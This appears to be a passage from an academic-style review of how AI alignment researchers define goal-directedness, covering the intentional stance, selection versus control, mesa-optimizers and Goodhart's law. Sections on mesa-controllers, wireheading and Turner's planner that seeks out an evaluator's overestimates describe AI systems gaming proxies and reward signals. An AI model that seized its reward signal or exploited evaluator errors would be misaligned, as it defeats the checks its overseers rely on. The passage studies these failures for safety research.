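Whether a system passes depends partly on how it receives information about the change. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, for example in words. By that standard, a language model with fixed parameters could pass if its instructions described the change and it acted accordingly.

MacDermott and colleagues object that this approach gives a yes or no where they would expect a matter of degree. They also object that it requires the modeller to label some variables as "mechanisms", meaning rules that govern how other variables behave, so the same mouse can count as an agent or not depending on whether the modeller has done this. But they admit that their own score covers only the situations a system actually encounters, a weakness that Kenton and colleagues' test is designed to avoid. Two almost identical policies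 can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they end up in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest recalculating their score after deliberate changes to the environment, which would combine the strengths of both methods.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Theorems in decision theory show that anyone with consistent enough preferences acts as if they were maximising expected utility, the average utility of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't imply that a highly capable AI system must pursue goals, as some people had concluded, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function.

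AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates his argument with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Every twitch is the best possible action under a rule that gives 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

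Dennett had raised the same difficulty against his own view. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because we already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

A more general form of this reply considers how much information it takes to state a goal, as well as what the goal predicts. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random at each of 20 junctions. A utility function tailored to its route has to specify all 20 turns, which takes 20 bits, the same as listing the turns directly. If the mouse instead heads for cheese, "it goes towards the cheese" is an equally short description whether there are 20 junctions or 2,000.

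Orseau and colleagues account for this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure goal-directedness towards things other than the system's own actions. Without a restriction like this, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

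Shah has agreed that it is meaningful to say a system maximises expected utility if the claim covers what the system would do in situations that never arise. He still thinks that arguments from consistency alone, with no assumptions about the world or about which utility functions to allow, give no reason to expect danger from AI.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues, however, that simplicity alone can't identify what an agent wants if the agent may be irrational. A mouse that always runs to the cheese may want it and be good at getting it, or may want to avoid it and be bad at avoiding it. Both descriptions are short and predict the same moves. In the corridor, Orseau and colleagues' formula gives both the same probability, 1/11, because it allows for an agent that makes the wrong choice every time.

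Dennett's strategy favours the first description because it starts from the assumption that the mouse is rational and wants food. That assumption is reasonable for mice, since any that reliably ran away from food would starve. It is less safe for an AI system, which may not want what animals want.

### AlphaGo with and without search

Adam Shimi argued that the definition of goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. People ask whether an AI system has goals because they want to know how safe and useful it will be, and both depend on what it does. If two systems would act identically in every possible situation, he wanted to call them equally goal-directed, even if one contained a giant lookup table and the other a little man. Researchers may have to examine a system's code to find out how it would behave, but Shimi treated the code as evidence, not as part of the definition.

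Richard Ngo compared goals to anger. An angry person may not punch anyone, and someone who isn't angry may pretend to be, so he expected a behavioural definition of anger to leave out much of what matters. Shimi replied that if real and pretended anger led to the same actions in every situation, the difference would be irrelevant to predicting a punch.

Ngo then turned to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which searches through a range of possible games before it moves. One part of it, the value network, estimates how good a position is without playing out any games. Ngo said that this network is still very good at Go on its own, and that an observer would find it hard to tell from the moves alone whether the network or the full program was playing. But knowing that they work differently is very useful for predicting what each will do in positions nobody has seen it play.

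This is a good reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't refute Shimi's definition. If the two programs would play differently in some positions, their complete behaviour differs, and Shimi can rate them differently. The value network also isn't a pure example of play without search, because a player who relies on it has to compare the positions that different moves would lead to. AlphaGo's policy network is a clearer example because it proposes moves directly. Orseau and colleagues use it to show that a purely reactive system can prompt us to take the intentional stance. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

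Ngo also doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically everywhere without thinking in basically the same way. An infinite lookup table could match a thinking machine's behaviour, but he saw no reason to shape everyday concepts around something nobody will ever meet. Shimi kept his view but conceded that the case for it was far less settled than he had assumed, because working out which aspects of behaviour matter might require assumptions about what happens inside the system. Another participant objected that goals cause behaviour, so caring about behaviour is no reason to define goals by it.

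Arguments about AI risk concern what a system will do in circumstances unlike any so far. Shah argued that even if the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour well up to now, that alone doesn't explain why it should continue to do so. In Shah's view, a case for AI risk also needs something like an account of the mechanism or of the kinds of solution that training tends to produce.

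### Doubts that anyone can measure goals

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and they aim much of their criticism at MacDermott and colleagues. Some of their objections are technical. In one example, a mouse in a maze without cheese may be searching or just wandering. In another, a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, so its moves can't show whether it wanted to be swallowed. The mouse scores zero in both cases, and Rajcic and Søgaard object that no mouse could score higher. But a zero here just means that the moves provide no evidence. MacDermott and colleagues say themselves that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there isn't one, and an experimenter who suspects that the mouse is searching can put cheese in the maze.

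Their example of two mice raises a more serious problem. The standard measure treats everything around the agent as a fixed environment, but two mice competing for the same cheese each have to consider what the other will do. If one mouse sees the other walking away from the cheese, it has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can analyse such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An AI system that deals with people and other AI systems faces much the same problem. This is a strong argument that the measure will be impractical outside simple settings, though a measure that is hard to compute can still be objective.

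Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. Many arrangements of weights can implement the same goal, and researchers also have to decide which networks to use as examples of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard cite Xu and Rivera, who trained a classifier to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback, on the view that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness. Such a classifier detects goals only if that view is correct.

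Their most general argument is that people who follow Dennett can't treat a goal as a description that helps someone predict a system and also claim to measure the system's real goal. Several such descriptions may be equally valid for different purposes, so a measurement shows only how well the system fits the model the researcher has chosen.

Dennett would accept part of this. He allows that two interpretations of a person may work about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. But he rejects the view he describes as "in the eye of the beholder", the phrase Rajcic and Søgaard chose for their title. How well each interpretation predicts is a fact about the person. Likewise, anyone who calculates the 80 per cent mouse's score with respect to cheese will get 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument therefore works against any claim to have discovered a system's one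 true goal. Researchers can still compare stated goals under stated conditions, and Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to this use of the measures if researchers make their assumptions clear.

If they are right, no company could show that a model is free of dangerous goals by running a goal detector on it. Arghal and colleagues, who cite the criticism, respond by combining behavioural tests with probes to judge a model's moves against the maze as the model represents it. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and watch how the systems behave. Observers could look for persistence or sensitivity to norms without deciding what goals the systems have.

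Such results are useful only if the simulation resembles the real world, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the resemblance will be hard to maintain because how people use AI agents keeps changing. To find out whether good behaviour in the simulation was merely strategic, researchers would still have to ask what the system is trying to achieve.

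## Selection and control as two kinds of optimisation

A thermostat has a goal on the feedback account but not on the search account. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two different clusters of processes, and that search belongs to only one of them. He was replying to Hubinger and colleagues, who define an optimizer as a system that searches internally, a definition that covers only the search cluster.

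*Selection* means evaluating candidates and choosing one before using any of them. An engineer designing a wing can simulate one shape, note its drag and try another. Testing a bad shape only takes time. It doesn't affect how well the next shape performs, and only the final choice matters. The simplest case is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others. Natural selection is much more powerful because it filters repeatedly.

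*Control* means steering a single process as it unfolds, with no chance to try the alternatives and start again. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors provide some information about how the flight is going, but it gets only one flight. Every turn affects both the result and which turns are still possible.

This explains why optimisation power is easier to measure in some cases than in others. Yudkowsky measures it by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one that occurred. If an engineer picks the best of 1,024 simulated wings, the alternatives and the rule for ranking them are already recorded. The missile flies only one path, so someone has to choose what to compare it with, such as random steering or a straight line. The missile also may not contain a rule for ranking flights.

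### The guided missile

Demski places his examples on a rough scale. A bottle cap is at one end, with no meaningful sensors or moving parts, although one reader pointed out that it pushes back harder as the pressure inside rises. Thermostats are next. Real ones store the target temperature, but Demski imagines similar devices with so many sensors and corrections that no single part represents the target. He thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this kind. A chess program is at the far end. It is a controller because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by selection.

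The guided missile, which comes just before the chess program, is the hardest case for the 2019 definition. Suppose an aircraft is 4 kilometres north of a missile and flying east at 300 metres per second, while the missile flies at 500. To stay directly south of the aircraft, the missile must also move east at 300 metres per second. This leaves 400 metres per second for moving north, since 500² − 300² = 400², so the missile will hit the aircraft in ten seconds if it steers 36.87 degrees east of north. If the aircraft turns, the missile measures the new course and recalculates its own heading.

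This missile has a model of how the aircraft moves and a representation of its target, and it uses both to set its course. But it solves a formula instead of comparing options, so it has no goal under the 2019 definition. Another missile might simulate 3,600 headings, one for each tenth of a degree, and choose the one that passes closest to the aircraft. It would steer 36.9 degrees east of north, and because it searched through options, it would have a goal under the same definition. Demski says he isn't sure how actual missiles work, but the example only requires that a missile could work this way.

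One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that they had focused on selection because systems that select probably behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. Given a very different input, such a system will still choose something that scores well, whereas a controller may stop working. He had little confidence in this argument, and accepted that a controller might also behave coherently across a wide range of situations. The two missiles don't support his argument, because both steer as if the aircraft will hold its present course. If the aircraft swerves too late for them to measure and correct for the new course, both will miss in the same way. He made a better point about harder tasks, saying he would be surprised if a missile could pick its own targets and evade countermeasures without search.

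Another reader argued that engineers resort to search when they don't know how to calculate the answer. The fastest way to warm a hot tub from 16 degrees to 39, for example, is to leave the heater on, so there is no need to search for a pattern of switching it on and off. Demski answered that search works best when the situation is well understood, as in chess, where the rules are known exactly and nothing is hidden. Both are partly right, since a chess program can search because it knows the rules, but it has to search because there is no known formula for the best move. If someone discovered such a formula, a program that used it would play better than today's programs, yet it would have no goal under the 2019 definition.

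### Processes inside other processes

The best way people know to build a powerful controller is to put selection inside it. We can judge the result as a selector, by how highly its plans score in its own model, or as a controller, by how good its results are in the world. The heating planner whose model leaves out the cooling unit may be a perfect selector even as the room gets colder.

Engineers also use selection to make controllers. For example, they can train a robot's control network by testing many versions of it in simulation. And a search may need something like control to run efficiently. A company that can afford only 20 trials of new alloys has to choose each one carefully, because it can't get the money back. Some search algorithms build a model of which candidates are likely to be good, and could search that model to decide what to test next.

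So much nesting makes it difficult to say exactly what separates selection from control, and Demski finds problems with every test he tries. Perfect feedback, for example, isn't necessary for selection, because chess programs select moves using rough estimates of how good a position is. It isn't sufficient either, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

Another test is whether earlier choices affect how good later ones are. Suppose a gambler has 100 coins and two slot machines whose odds never change. Demski considers this control, even though it looks like selection in that one pull doesn't affect the next. The gambler bears every loss, and must weigh trying the less familiar machine against using the one that has paid better so far. If a casino employee tested the same machines only to report which pays more, that would be selection.

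This suggests that in selection only the end result matters, while in control everything along the way matters too. Demski likes this test best, but it doesn't fit natural selection, which he considers an obvious case of selection even though it never stops to deliver a final result. One reader added that natural selection can only modify existing organisms, which are a large part of the environment in which new ones have to survive. Ngo thought it could make sense to call evolution a controller, since to someone trying to wipe out a virus that keeps mutating, evolution seems to steer towards a world that still contains the virus.

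Demski ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis more than two kinds of object, though he says he is "still somewhat confused". This fits the chess program well, since we can study it either as a player trying to win a game or as a procedure for comparing moves. But the two analyses need different evidence. Researchers can show that a system controls something by observing how well it steers, while showing that it selects requires finding candidates and a way of evaluating them inside the system. They can therefore identify a system as a controller well before they know whether it searches.

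### Other ways to draw the distinction

In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, David Manheim adds a third type, *direct solution*, for problems that can be solved without looking through candidates. He uses the development of a space rocket as an example. Engineers first solve simplified equations to settle the basic design, which is direct solution. They then simulate many detailed designs and keep the best, which is selection. Testing real rockets mixes selection with control, and guiding the finished rocket is purely control.

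Manheim places gradient descent somewhere between selection and control. It moves through the space of possible settings one step at a time, and each step depends on where the last one ended. But in almost all applications the quality of the intermediate settings doesn't matter, so he counts it as selection in practice.

Direct solution is a useful addition to selection and control, but it doesn't fit neatly as a third type, because it describes how a system calculates an answer, while control describes the situation in which the system has to use one. The missile that solves for its heading is using direct solution to carry out control. Manheim says that a rocket's guidance is closer to direct solution than to simulation, because it has to produce answers quickly enough to steer by.

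Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, distinguishes the two kinds of optimisation by where the options are. A route planner searches a map, meaning any model of the world, while a thermostat works directly on the territory, the world itself. Suppose someone has 100 rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. With a balance, they can compare each rock with the reference and then with the best rock so far, which takes up to 199 weighings. Or they can weigh all the rocks on a scale, enter the results in a spreadsheet and run the same procedure on the numbers.

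The spreadsheet is more useful if there will be more references later. Ten references would take up to 1,990 weighings on the balance, but only 110 on the scale, one for each rock and one for each reference. Someone could also make the spreadsheet before knowing the task. But the scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, and someone still has to find the right rock in the pile. The balance avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on a map of the pile.

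Wentworth thinks this is usually the distinction people have in mind when they talk about selection and control, because alternatives that never happen can exist only in a model. But comparing rocks on a balance is selection without a map, and the missile that solves a formula uses a map without selection. It is clearer to keep the questions apart:

| System | Compares candidates | Uses a model | Gets another try |
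|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | no |
| Plant | not as far as anyone knows | not obviously | no |
| Missile that solves a formula | no | yes | no |
| Chess program | yes | yes | only inside its model |
| Rocks on a balance | yes | no | yes |

Some readers objected that map and territory differ only in degree. A missile might follow satellite coordinates to the right area and then use its own sensors to find the target. A person looking for an ice cream stand looks back and forth between a map on their phone and the park. Many systems combine a model with direct observation in this way, but it still matters how far they rely on the model. If a missile's coordinates are wrong, it will miss unless it switches to its sensors in time, however good they are.

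Oliver Sourbut, another alignment researcher, starts from a single decision. In *deliberation*, a system proposes options, promotes some over others, and acts on the result. A *reaction* is the limiting case with only one proposal. Control consists of repeated reactions, as in a thermostat, or repeated deliberations, as in a chess program. On this account, selection takes place within a decision and control over a series of decisions, so the two are not alternatives.

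Sourbut stresses that good proposals matter as well as good evaluation, and that discussions tend to neglect proposals. A system that thinks of three strong moves may do better than one that thinks of 300 weak ones. If its proposals keep improving, it may eventually need only one. By this standard, a chess master who immediately sees and plays the right move is reacting and a beginner who weighs ten bad moves is deliberating, but most people would say that both are trying to win.

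### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In 2020, Demski applied his distinction to trained networks. Researchers had been discussing networks that kept improving at a task after training had ended and their parameters were fixed. Some took this as evidence that the networks were mesa-optimizers. One reader objected that such a network might just follow a simple rule, such as nine times out of ten choosing the image that had earned the most in the last ten steps, and otherwise choosing at random. This rule adapts to what happens and steers towards reward, but it doesn't predict the results of possible actions.

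Demski calls a trained network a *mesa-searcher* if it runs an internal search to achieve an objective. A *mesa-controller* is any trained network that steers effectively towards an objective, whether it searches, works like a thermostat or has memorised effective actions. Every effective mesa-searcher is therefore also a mesa-controller. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search, mainly because he thinks equally effective systems are equally worrying. *Consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* presents much the same idea, using "consequentialist" for models that accomplish goals in the world with or without search.

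One reason to worry less about mesa-controllers is that it is hard to see why a network would memorise good strategies for an objective it never trained on. Demski replies that a network without search would compress its strategies into something simpler rather than literally memorise them, and the simpler version might work in training but go wrong elsewhere. Even if mesa-controllers did turn out to be less dangerous, they would be an easier case to guard against, which is no reason to leave them out of the definition.

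He also thinks the word "search" is too ambiguous to base a definition on. His scale starts with brute-force search, followed by searches that use rules of thumb to save effort. Methods such as Newton's come next. They use the structure of a problem but still work through a series of estimates, whereas calculus gives the answer directly. Decision trees, which run a few tests and then return a stored answer, need very little computation, and lookup tables need almost none.

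Take a square sheet of card with sides of 12 centimetres. If someone cuts a square with sides of x centimetres from each corner and folds up the edges, they get an open box with a volume of x(12 − 2x)² cubic centimetres. There are at least four ways to find the cut that makes the biggest box:

- **Brute-force search** tries every cut from 0.1 to 5.9 centimetres in steps of 0.1. Cuts of 1.9 and 2.1 both give a volume of about 127.76, and a cut of 2 gives 128, which is the best of the 59.
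- **Newton's method** looks for a cut at which the slope of the volume, 12(x − 2)(x − 6), is zero. Starting from a guess of 1, it moves to 1.83, 1.994 and 1.99999.
- **Calculus** solves the problem for a sheet of any width s. The slope is (s − 2x)(s − 6x), which is zero at x = s/6, or 2 for this sheet. The other solution, s/2, leaves no box.
- **A lookup table** says to cut 1 centimetre from a 6-centimetre sheet, 2 from a 12-centimetre sheet and 3 from an 18-centimetre sheet.

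If searching means comparing candidates by their scores, only the first method searches. Newton's method goes through several candidates without calculating a volume. If its first guess is 5, it moves to 6.5, then 6.05, and settles at 6 because the slope is zero there too. Cuts of that size divide the sheet into four squares and leave no box.

If searching means going through a series of candidates, Newton's method counts as searching but calculus doesn't. If it means working out an answer from a description of what is wanted, both count. But under that second definition, a program that just divides the sheet's width by six would not be searching, even though it gives the same answers as calculus for every square sheet.

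The category of lookup tables also has no sharp boundary. A decision tree might assign a cut of 1 centimetre to sheets narrower than 9 centimetres, 2 to sheets up to 15, and 3 to sheets up to 21. The table has no entry for a 13-centimetre sheet, but the tree gives a box of 162 cubic centimetres, close to the maximum of 162.7. Demski proposes including all of these methods when they steer effectively, without drawing a line anywhere on the scale.

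### Whether every competent system is a controller

Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" then covers any highly competent policy. He saw no need for a new term and preferred to say "competent policy" and add, when needed, that some competent policies search, some learn, and some do neither.

Demski accepted that his definition was too broad and added that the system must not be "totally myopic" (short-sighted). A program that answers questions very well, but gives each answer without regard to what happens afterwards, isn't steering the world in any particular direction, even if its answers are harmful. He said he didn't know which definition of myopia to use.

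The thermostat is a difficult case because it is a standard example of control, yet it responds only to the present temperature and never plans ahead. Unlike the question-answering program, it has feedback. But feedback isn't enough for control, because a chatbot's reply affects the next message it receives whether or not the chatbot is steering the conversation toward an outcome. The feedback also has to bring the system closer to some outcome, and with that condition added, the definition amounts to the feedback account of goals.

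In the same exchange, Demski said he used to define an agent as both a searcher and a controller, meaning something that uses an internal search to carry out a task in the outside world. A chess program meets this definition. An algorithm that trains a network offline does not, because it only searches, and neither does the missile that solves a formula, because it only controls. Demski thought the definition might be too restrictive. Ngo liked it, and remarked that evolution searches through repeated control, whereas humans control things through repeated search.

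Ngo was less sure that "search" was the right word for what goes on inside an agent. Someone who writes a poem or a proof one line at a time, guided by intuition, may produce something very specific without exploring any alternatives. He suggested "design", which leaves open how the result came about. If an agent is a controller that designs what it does, the missile might be an agent after all, because it works out a course to fit its target.

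## What Goodhart's law shows about a system's goal

A heat-seeking missile may chase a burning flare instead of an aircraft. Heat usually indicates an engine, but a pilot can break that link by dropping a flare. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a similar breakdown in monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control.

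A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome someone wants. A *Goodhart effect* is the weakening of the link between the two once someone or something optimises the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds:

- **Regressional:** the proxy contains some noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors.
- **Extremal:** optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, such as winds too strong for the instrument that measures them.
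- **Causal:** the optimiser's own actions change the relationship, as when people build so many windmills in one area that they slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** someone with different aims exploits the proxy, as the pilot does with the flare.

The regressional kind is the easiest to calculate. Suppose applicants for a job take a test, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If someone scores 3, how much of that is ability? Since ability and luck vary in exactly the same way, each accounts on average for half of the score, so the applicant's expected ability is 1.5. More generally,

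expected ability = score × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

With three times as much variance in luck as in ability, a score of 3 would suggest an ability of only 0.75.

The more applicants an employer tests, the further the winner's ability tends to fall below the winning score. If ability and test error have equal variances, the best score among 10 applicants averages about 2.2, and the winner's ability averages about 1.1. Among 1,000 applicants, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and ability has doubled, but the employer has still found a better applicant. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because no inexact measure can avoid it. In this simple case, though, it does no harm, since the top scorer is still the best choice.

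Knowing that a proxy is imperfect may not help an agent choose a better action. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent whose true goal is the proxy plus an unknown correction, where every possible correction is as likely as its opposite. The corrections cancel out on average, so the agent should maximise the proxy as if it were the true goal. For example, if a heating planner knows that its owner has strong feelings about draughts but has no information about whether she likes or hates them, it has no reason to change its plan until it finds out.

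### Letting two quantities come apart

As long as a proxy and an outcome vary together, a system's behaviour can't show which of them it pursues. Goodhart's law suggests testing this by seeing which one the system keeps on target when the two stop varying together.

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and puts a candle beside its sensor, which keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat leaves the heater off until the sensor cools to 20, when the room is at 15, and then holds the room there. The thermostat is working as it did before the candle was there. It keeps the sensor at 20, and this keeps the room at 20 only when the two temperatures match.

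This test combines ideas from several sources, none of which states it as the definition of a goal. Manheim and Garrabrant explain how proxies and outcomes diverge, but they do so to classify failures. The experiments closest to this test separated light from predators for plankton, and cheese from its usual corner for maze-running agents.

One difficulty with the test is deciding where to stop separating quantities. If the sensor ages and reads 2 degrees too high, the thermostat will keep the reading at 20 degrees while the sensor is at 18. An experimenter could separate quantities in this way all along the wire, until only the signal that operates the switch stayed on target. By the same reasoning, all that anyone wants is a certain pattern of activity in their own brain. An experimenter can therefore use the test to compare named quantities, but not to pick out one true goal from all the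 possibilities.

Putting a candle beside a thermometer can test whether a system pursues the reading or the room's actual temperature, but the test can confuse a mistake with a goal. A woman who heats her room by watching the thermometer will let the room get cold if she hasn't noticed the candle. If someone tells her about it, she will move it, because she wanted a warm room all along. A fair test therefore has to give the system the relevant information, if it can use any. A planner with a second thermometer across the room might work out that something is warming the first one, and ignore that thermometer. The planner would then keep the room close to 20 degrees where a simple thermostat would fail, though two candles might still fool it.

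The example is more revealing if the planner itself can separate the reading from the room's temperature. Suppose it can light the candle. If it does so because that is an easier way to get a reading of 20 than heating the room, and its model correctly predicts that the room will stay cold, then it is pursuing the reading. AI researchers call it *wireheading* when a system takes control of its own reward signal in this way.

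### Whether the law applies to control

The candle isn't quite a Goodhart effect, because the thermostat didn't cause the sensor's reading to differ from the room's temperature. A thermostat mounted just above a radiator does show a causal Goodhart effect, even though it never compares options. When it runs the heater, warm air reaches the sensor before it reaches the rest of the room, so the thermostat turns the heater off too early.

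David Manheim argues that some kinds of Goodhart effect matter more in selection and others matter more in control. Regressional and extremal effects are especially harmful in selection. For example, a program that compares spacecraft routes only by fuel use might choose one that passes so close to the sun that the crew would die. The system that steers the spacecraft has a narrower task, because the designers have already chosen the route. Causal effects matter more in control, because the steering system can't undo a mistake and start again. They can also occur in selection, for example if engineers test so many rockets that debris from early tests endangers later ones.

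Causal Goodhart effects don't require much optimisation. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim gives the example of filling a cup. Someone who tries too hard to fill it to the top may spill the water, which is an extremal effect. But someone who moves the cup next to a wall to catch more water may break it without having optimised much. He adds that most current control systems hardly optimise at all and "simply execute an adaptive program".

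A reader of Manheim's posts tentatively suggested applying Goodhart's law only to selection, with a possible exception for causal effects. In selection, one can compare the rule for scoring candidates with what people wanted from it. In control, the reader argued, observers infer a system's goal from what it steers towards, so there is no separate proxy to compare with the goal. A controller that did contain an explicit scoring rule would probably be using it to select plans, so the law would apply to that part. The reader soon conceded that the law might apply to controllers in a more complicated way.

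The thermostat shows why that concession was right. Its dial and sensor explicitly define a target, which anyone can compare with what the owner wants, even though the thermostat doesn't select anything.

The reader's suggestion works better for regressional effects. If a thermostat's sensor has random errors, the room will sometimes be slightly too warm and sometimes slightly too cool, and over a day the errors will roughly cancel. But a planner that compares 3,000 plans using noisy predictions picks the plan that looks best, which is probably one whose value it has overestimated. Selection therefore turns random errors into a bias in one direction, which control alone doesn't do.

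### Agents that aim at an evaluation

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this bias makes one common way of designing AI systems a bad idea. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about working hard, or about how highly she would rate his plans for the day. At first, he would study either way. But a boy who cares about the ratings might notice that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher. If he became clever enough, he might find a plan that had nothing to do with school but made his mental model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such a plan.

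Turner applies this to a machine for making diamonds. One part, the planner, proposes plans, and another, the evaluator, estimates how many diamonds each would produce. If the planner is trying to get high estimates, it will look for plans that the evaluator overrates, and the more plans it considers, the bigger the errors it will find. This can happen even if the evaluator is a calculation inside the machine that nothing can tamper with. Turner thinks that building a machine in which one part seeks out another's errors is a mistake, and that people should instead try to build one that cares about diamonds.

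He does not object to planning itself. Someone who thinks of three ways to get to the shops and takes the best one also relies on estimates. But three plans are unlikely to include one that is disastrously overrated, and the person wants to get to the shops rather than to think highly of the route.

Rohin Shah replied that Turner had described the risks of one approach without comparing them with the risks of the other. The mother also has to get her son to care about the right thing, and she might accidentally raise a boy who values difficulty and takes harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, people training the diamond machine might reward it for a picture of diamonds that they mistook for real ones. The machine could then come to value pictures of diamonds and pursue them just as effectively. Shah thinks strong optimisation for slightly the wrong thing leads to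 bad outcomes whether the error is in an evaluator or in the system's own values. He added that an evaluator can be imperfect as long as the system can't find the remaining errors.

Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect either. A machine that cares about diamonds in all but a few odd situations will probably still make a lot of diamonds. But a search for the highest rating can go wrong because of a single overrated plan among an astronomical number. He also argued that a machine that cares about diamonds will try to avoid errors about them, whereas one that cares about ratings will look for errors.

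Shah doubted that the difference was so clear. A machine that values diamonds might find that allowing some impurities saved energy, and would then have to decide how impure a stone could be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency would tend to lead it to things that its concept of a diamond wrongly included.

Suppose one machine wants diamonds and another wants high ratings, and both learn that a plan rated at a thousand diamonds would produce none. The first machine will drop the plan, but the second will keep it as long as the rating stays high. Turner is therefore right that these are two different goals, even if they lead to the same behaviour for years. But Shah is also right that a machine can have a goal other than high ratings and still not want what people wanted. For example, a machine that wants pictures of diamonds would drop a highly rated plan if it learned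 that the plan would produce no pictures.

Good values don't remove the bias that comes from comparing many plans. Turner accepts that people with decent values sometimes fool themselves, for example by deciding that an expensive laptop is worth buying because it helps the economy. One reader added that people consider only a few options at a time and still invent cults and dangerous ideologies.

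### Proxy failure in brains, markets and ecosystems

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying one cent for each tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the city, and some residents began breeding rats for their tails. When the payments stopped, the breeders released the rats. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use this story to introduce what they call *proxy failure*, which they argue is a risk in any complex goal-oriented system, whether or not anyone in it is trying to cheat.

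In this account, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* on the basis of a proxy. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it, such as breeding rats, serve the goal less well than others.

For John and colleagues, the regulator in a goal-oriented system needs an apparent goal and some way to influence the agents through feedback, but it doesn't need to be aware of the goal or represent it. The regulator can be a government, a market, a part of the brain or a population of peahens. The agents don't need to intend anything either, and might be patterns of brain activity that compete for attention.

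Addiction can be seen as an example of Goodhart's law. The brain uses dopamine as a rough measure of how valuable an action is, and strengthens the habits that produce dopamine. Many addictive drugs affect dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking them even as the person's health gets worse.

In a company, managers who want profit may judge the sales department by its revenue, and the department may judge its staff by how many calls they make. The staff can then make more calls by keeping each one short, even if they sell less. Each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. The risk of bankruptcy limits how far these goals can diverge from profit.

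Peahens judge males by their plumage, which can indicate a healthy mate. If males find easier ways to look impressive, the plumage becomes less informative. But Nonacs, one of the commentators on the article, objected that this might not be a failure. On this view, a peahen's true goal is to have successful offspring. Choosing an attractive mate serves that goal even if his plumage indicates nothing about his health, because he gives her attractive sons, who will find mates more easily.

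Pernu, another commentator, thought that words such as "goal" and "agent" were misleading in an account meant to cover unconscious processes. He proposed describing proxy failure as two control systems that each adjust to the other. Whether the result counts as a failure then depends on which system one judges it by. Addiction, for example, is a failure for the person even though the dopamine system is working as it should. Bartlett, by contrast, objected that John and colleagues had blurred the difference between people, who choose actions for a purpose, and natural selection, which has none.

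John and colleagues replied that no single goal is correct, and that proxy failure always depends on what one takes the regulator, the goal and the agents to be. They said they had never meant to equate natural selection with human choice, only to point out that proxies can fail in similar ways in both. They also thought Pernu had kept the concept of a goal under another name, because a control system has a target state. Pernu had suggested judging success from the standpoint of the larger system, but they answered that this would sometimes give the wrong result. If a company makes its products addictive to raise profits, they argued, the customers' goals should matter more than the market's.

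Their reply also distinguishes *open* from *closed* proxy failure. In closed failure, optimising the proxy makes it less accurate, as happened with the rat tails and the thermostat above the radiator. In open failure, the proxy is poor for some other reason, such as the candle. Relying more heavily on a proxy usually makes a closed failure worse but may do no harm in an open one.

John and colleagues use "goal" for whatever the proxy is meant to serve, so they would call the room's temperature the goal and the sensor reading the proxy. But if we identify a system's goal by what it keeps on target when the two diverge, the thermostat's goal is the reading. The same ambiguity causes much of the argument about peahens. If an experimenter gave a sickly male a magnificent tail and the peahens chose him, that would be evidence that they were pursuing the tail and not health. It wouldn't show whether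 natural selection had favoured this preference because it led to healthier offspring or to more attractive sons.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse. He starts from a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which describes the world by a list of features people care about, such as happiness and beauty. The proxy covers only some of these features. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one feature means reducing another.

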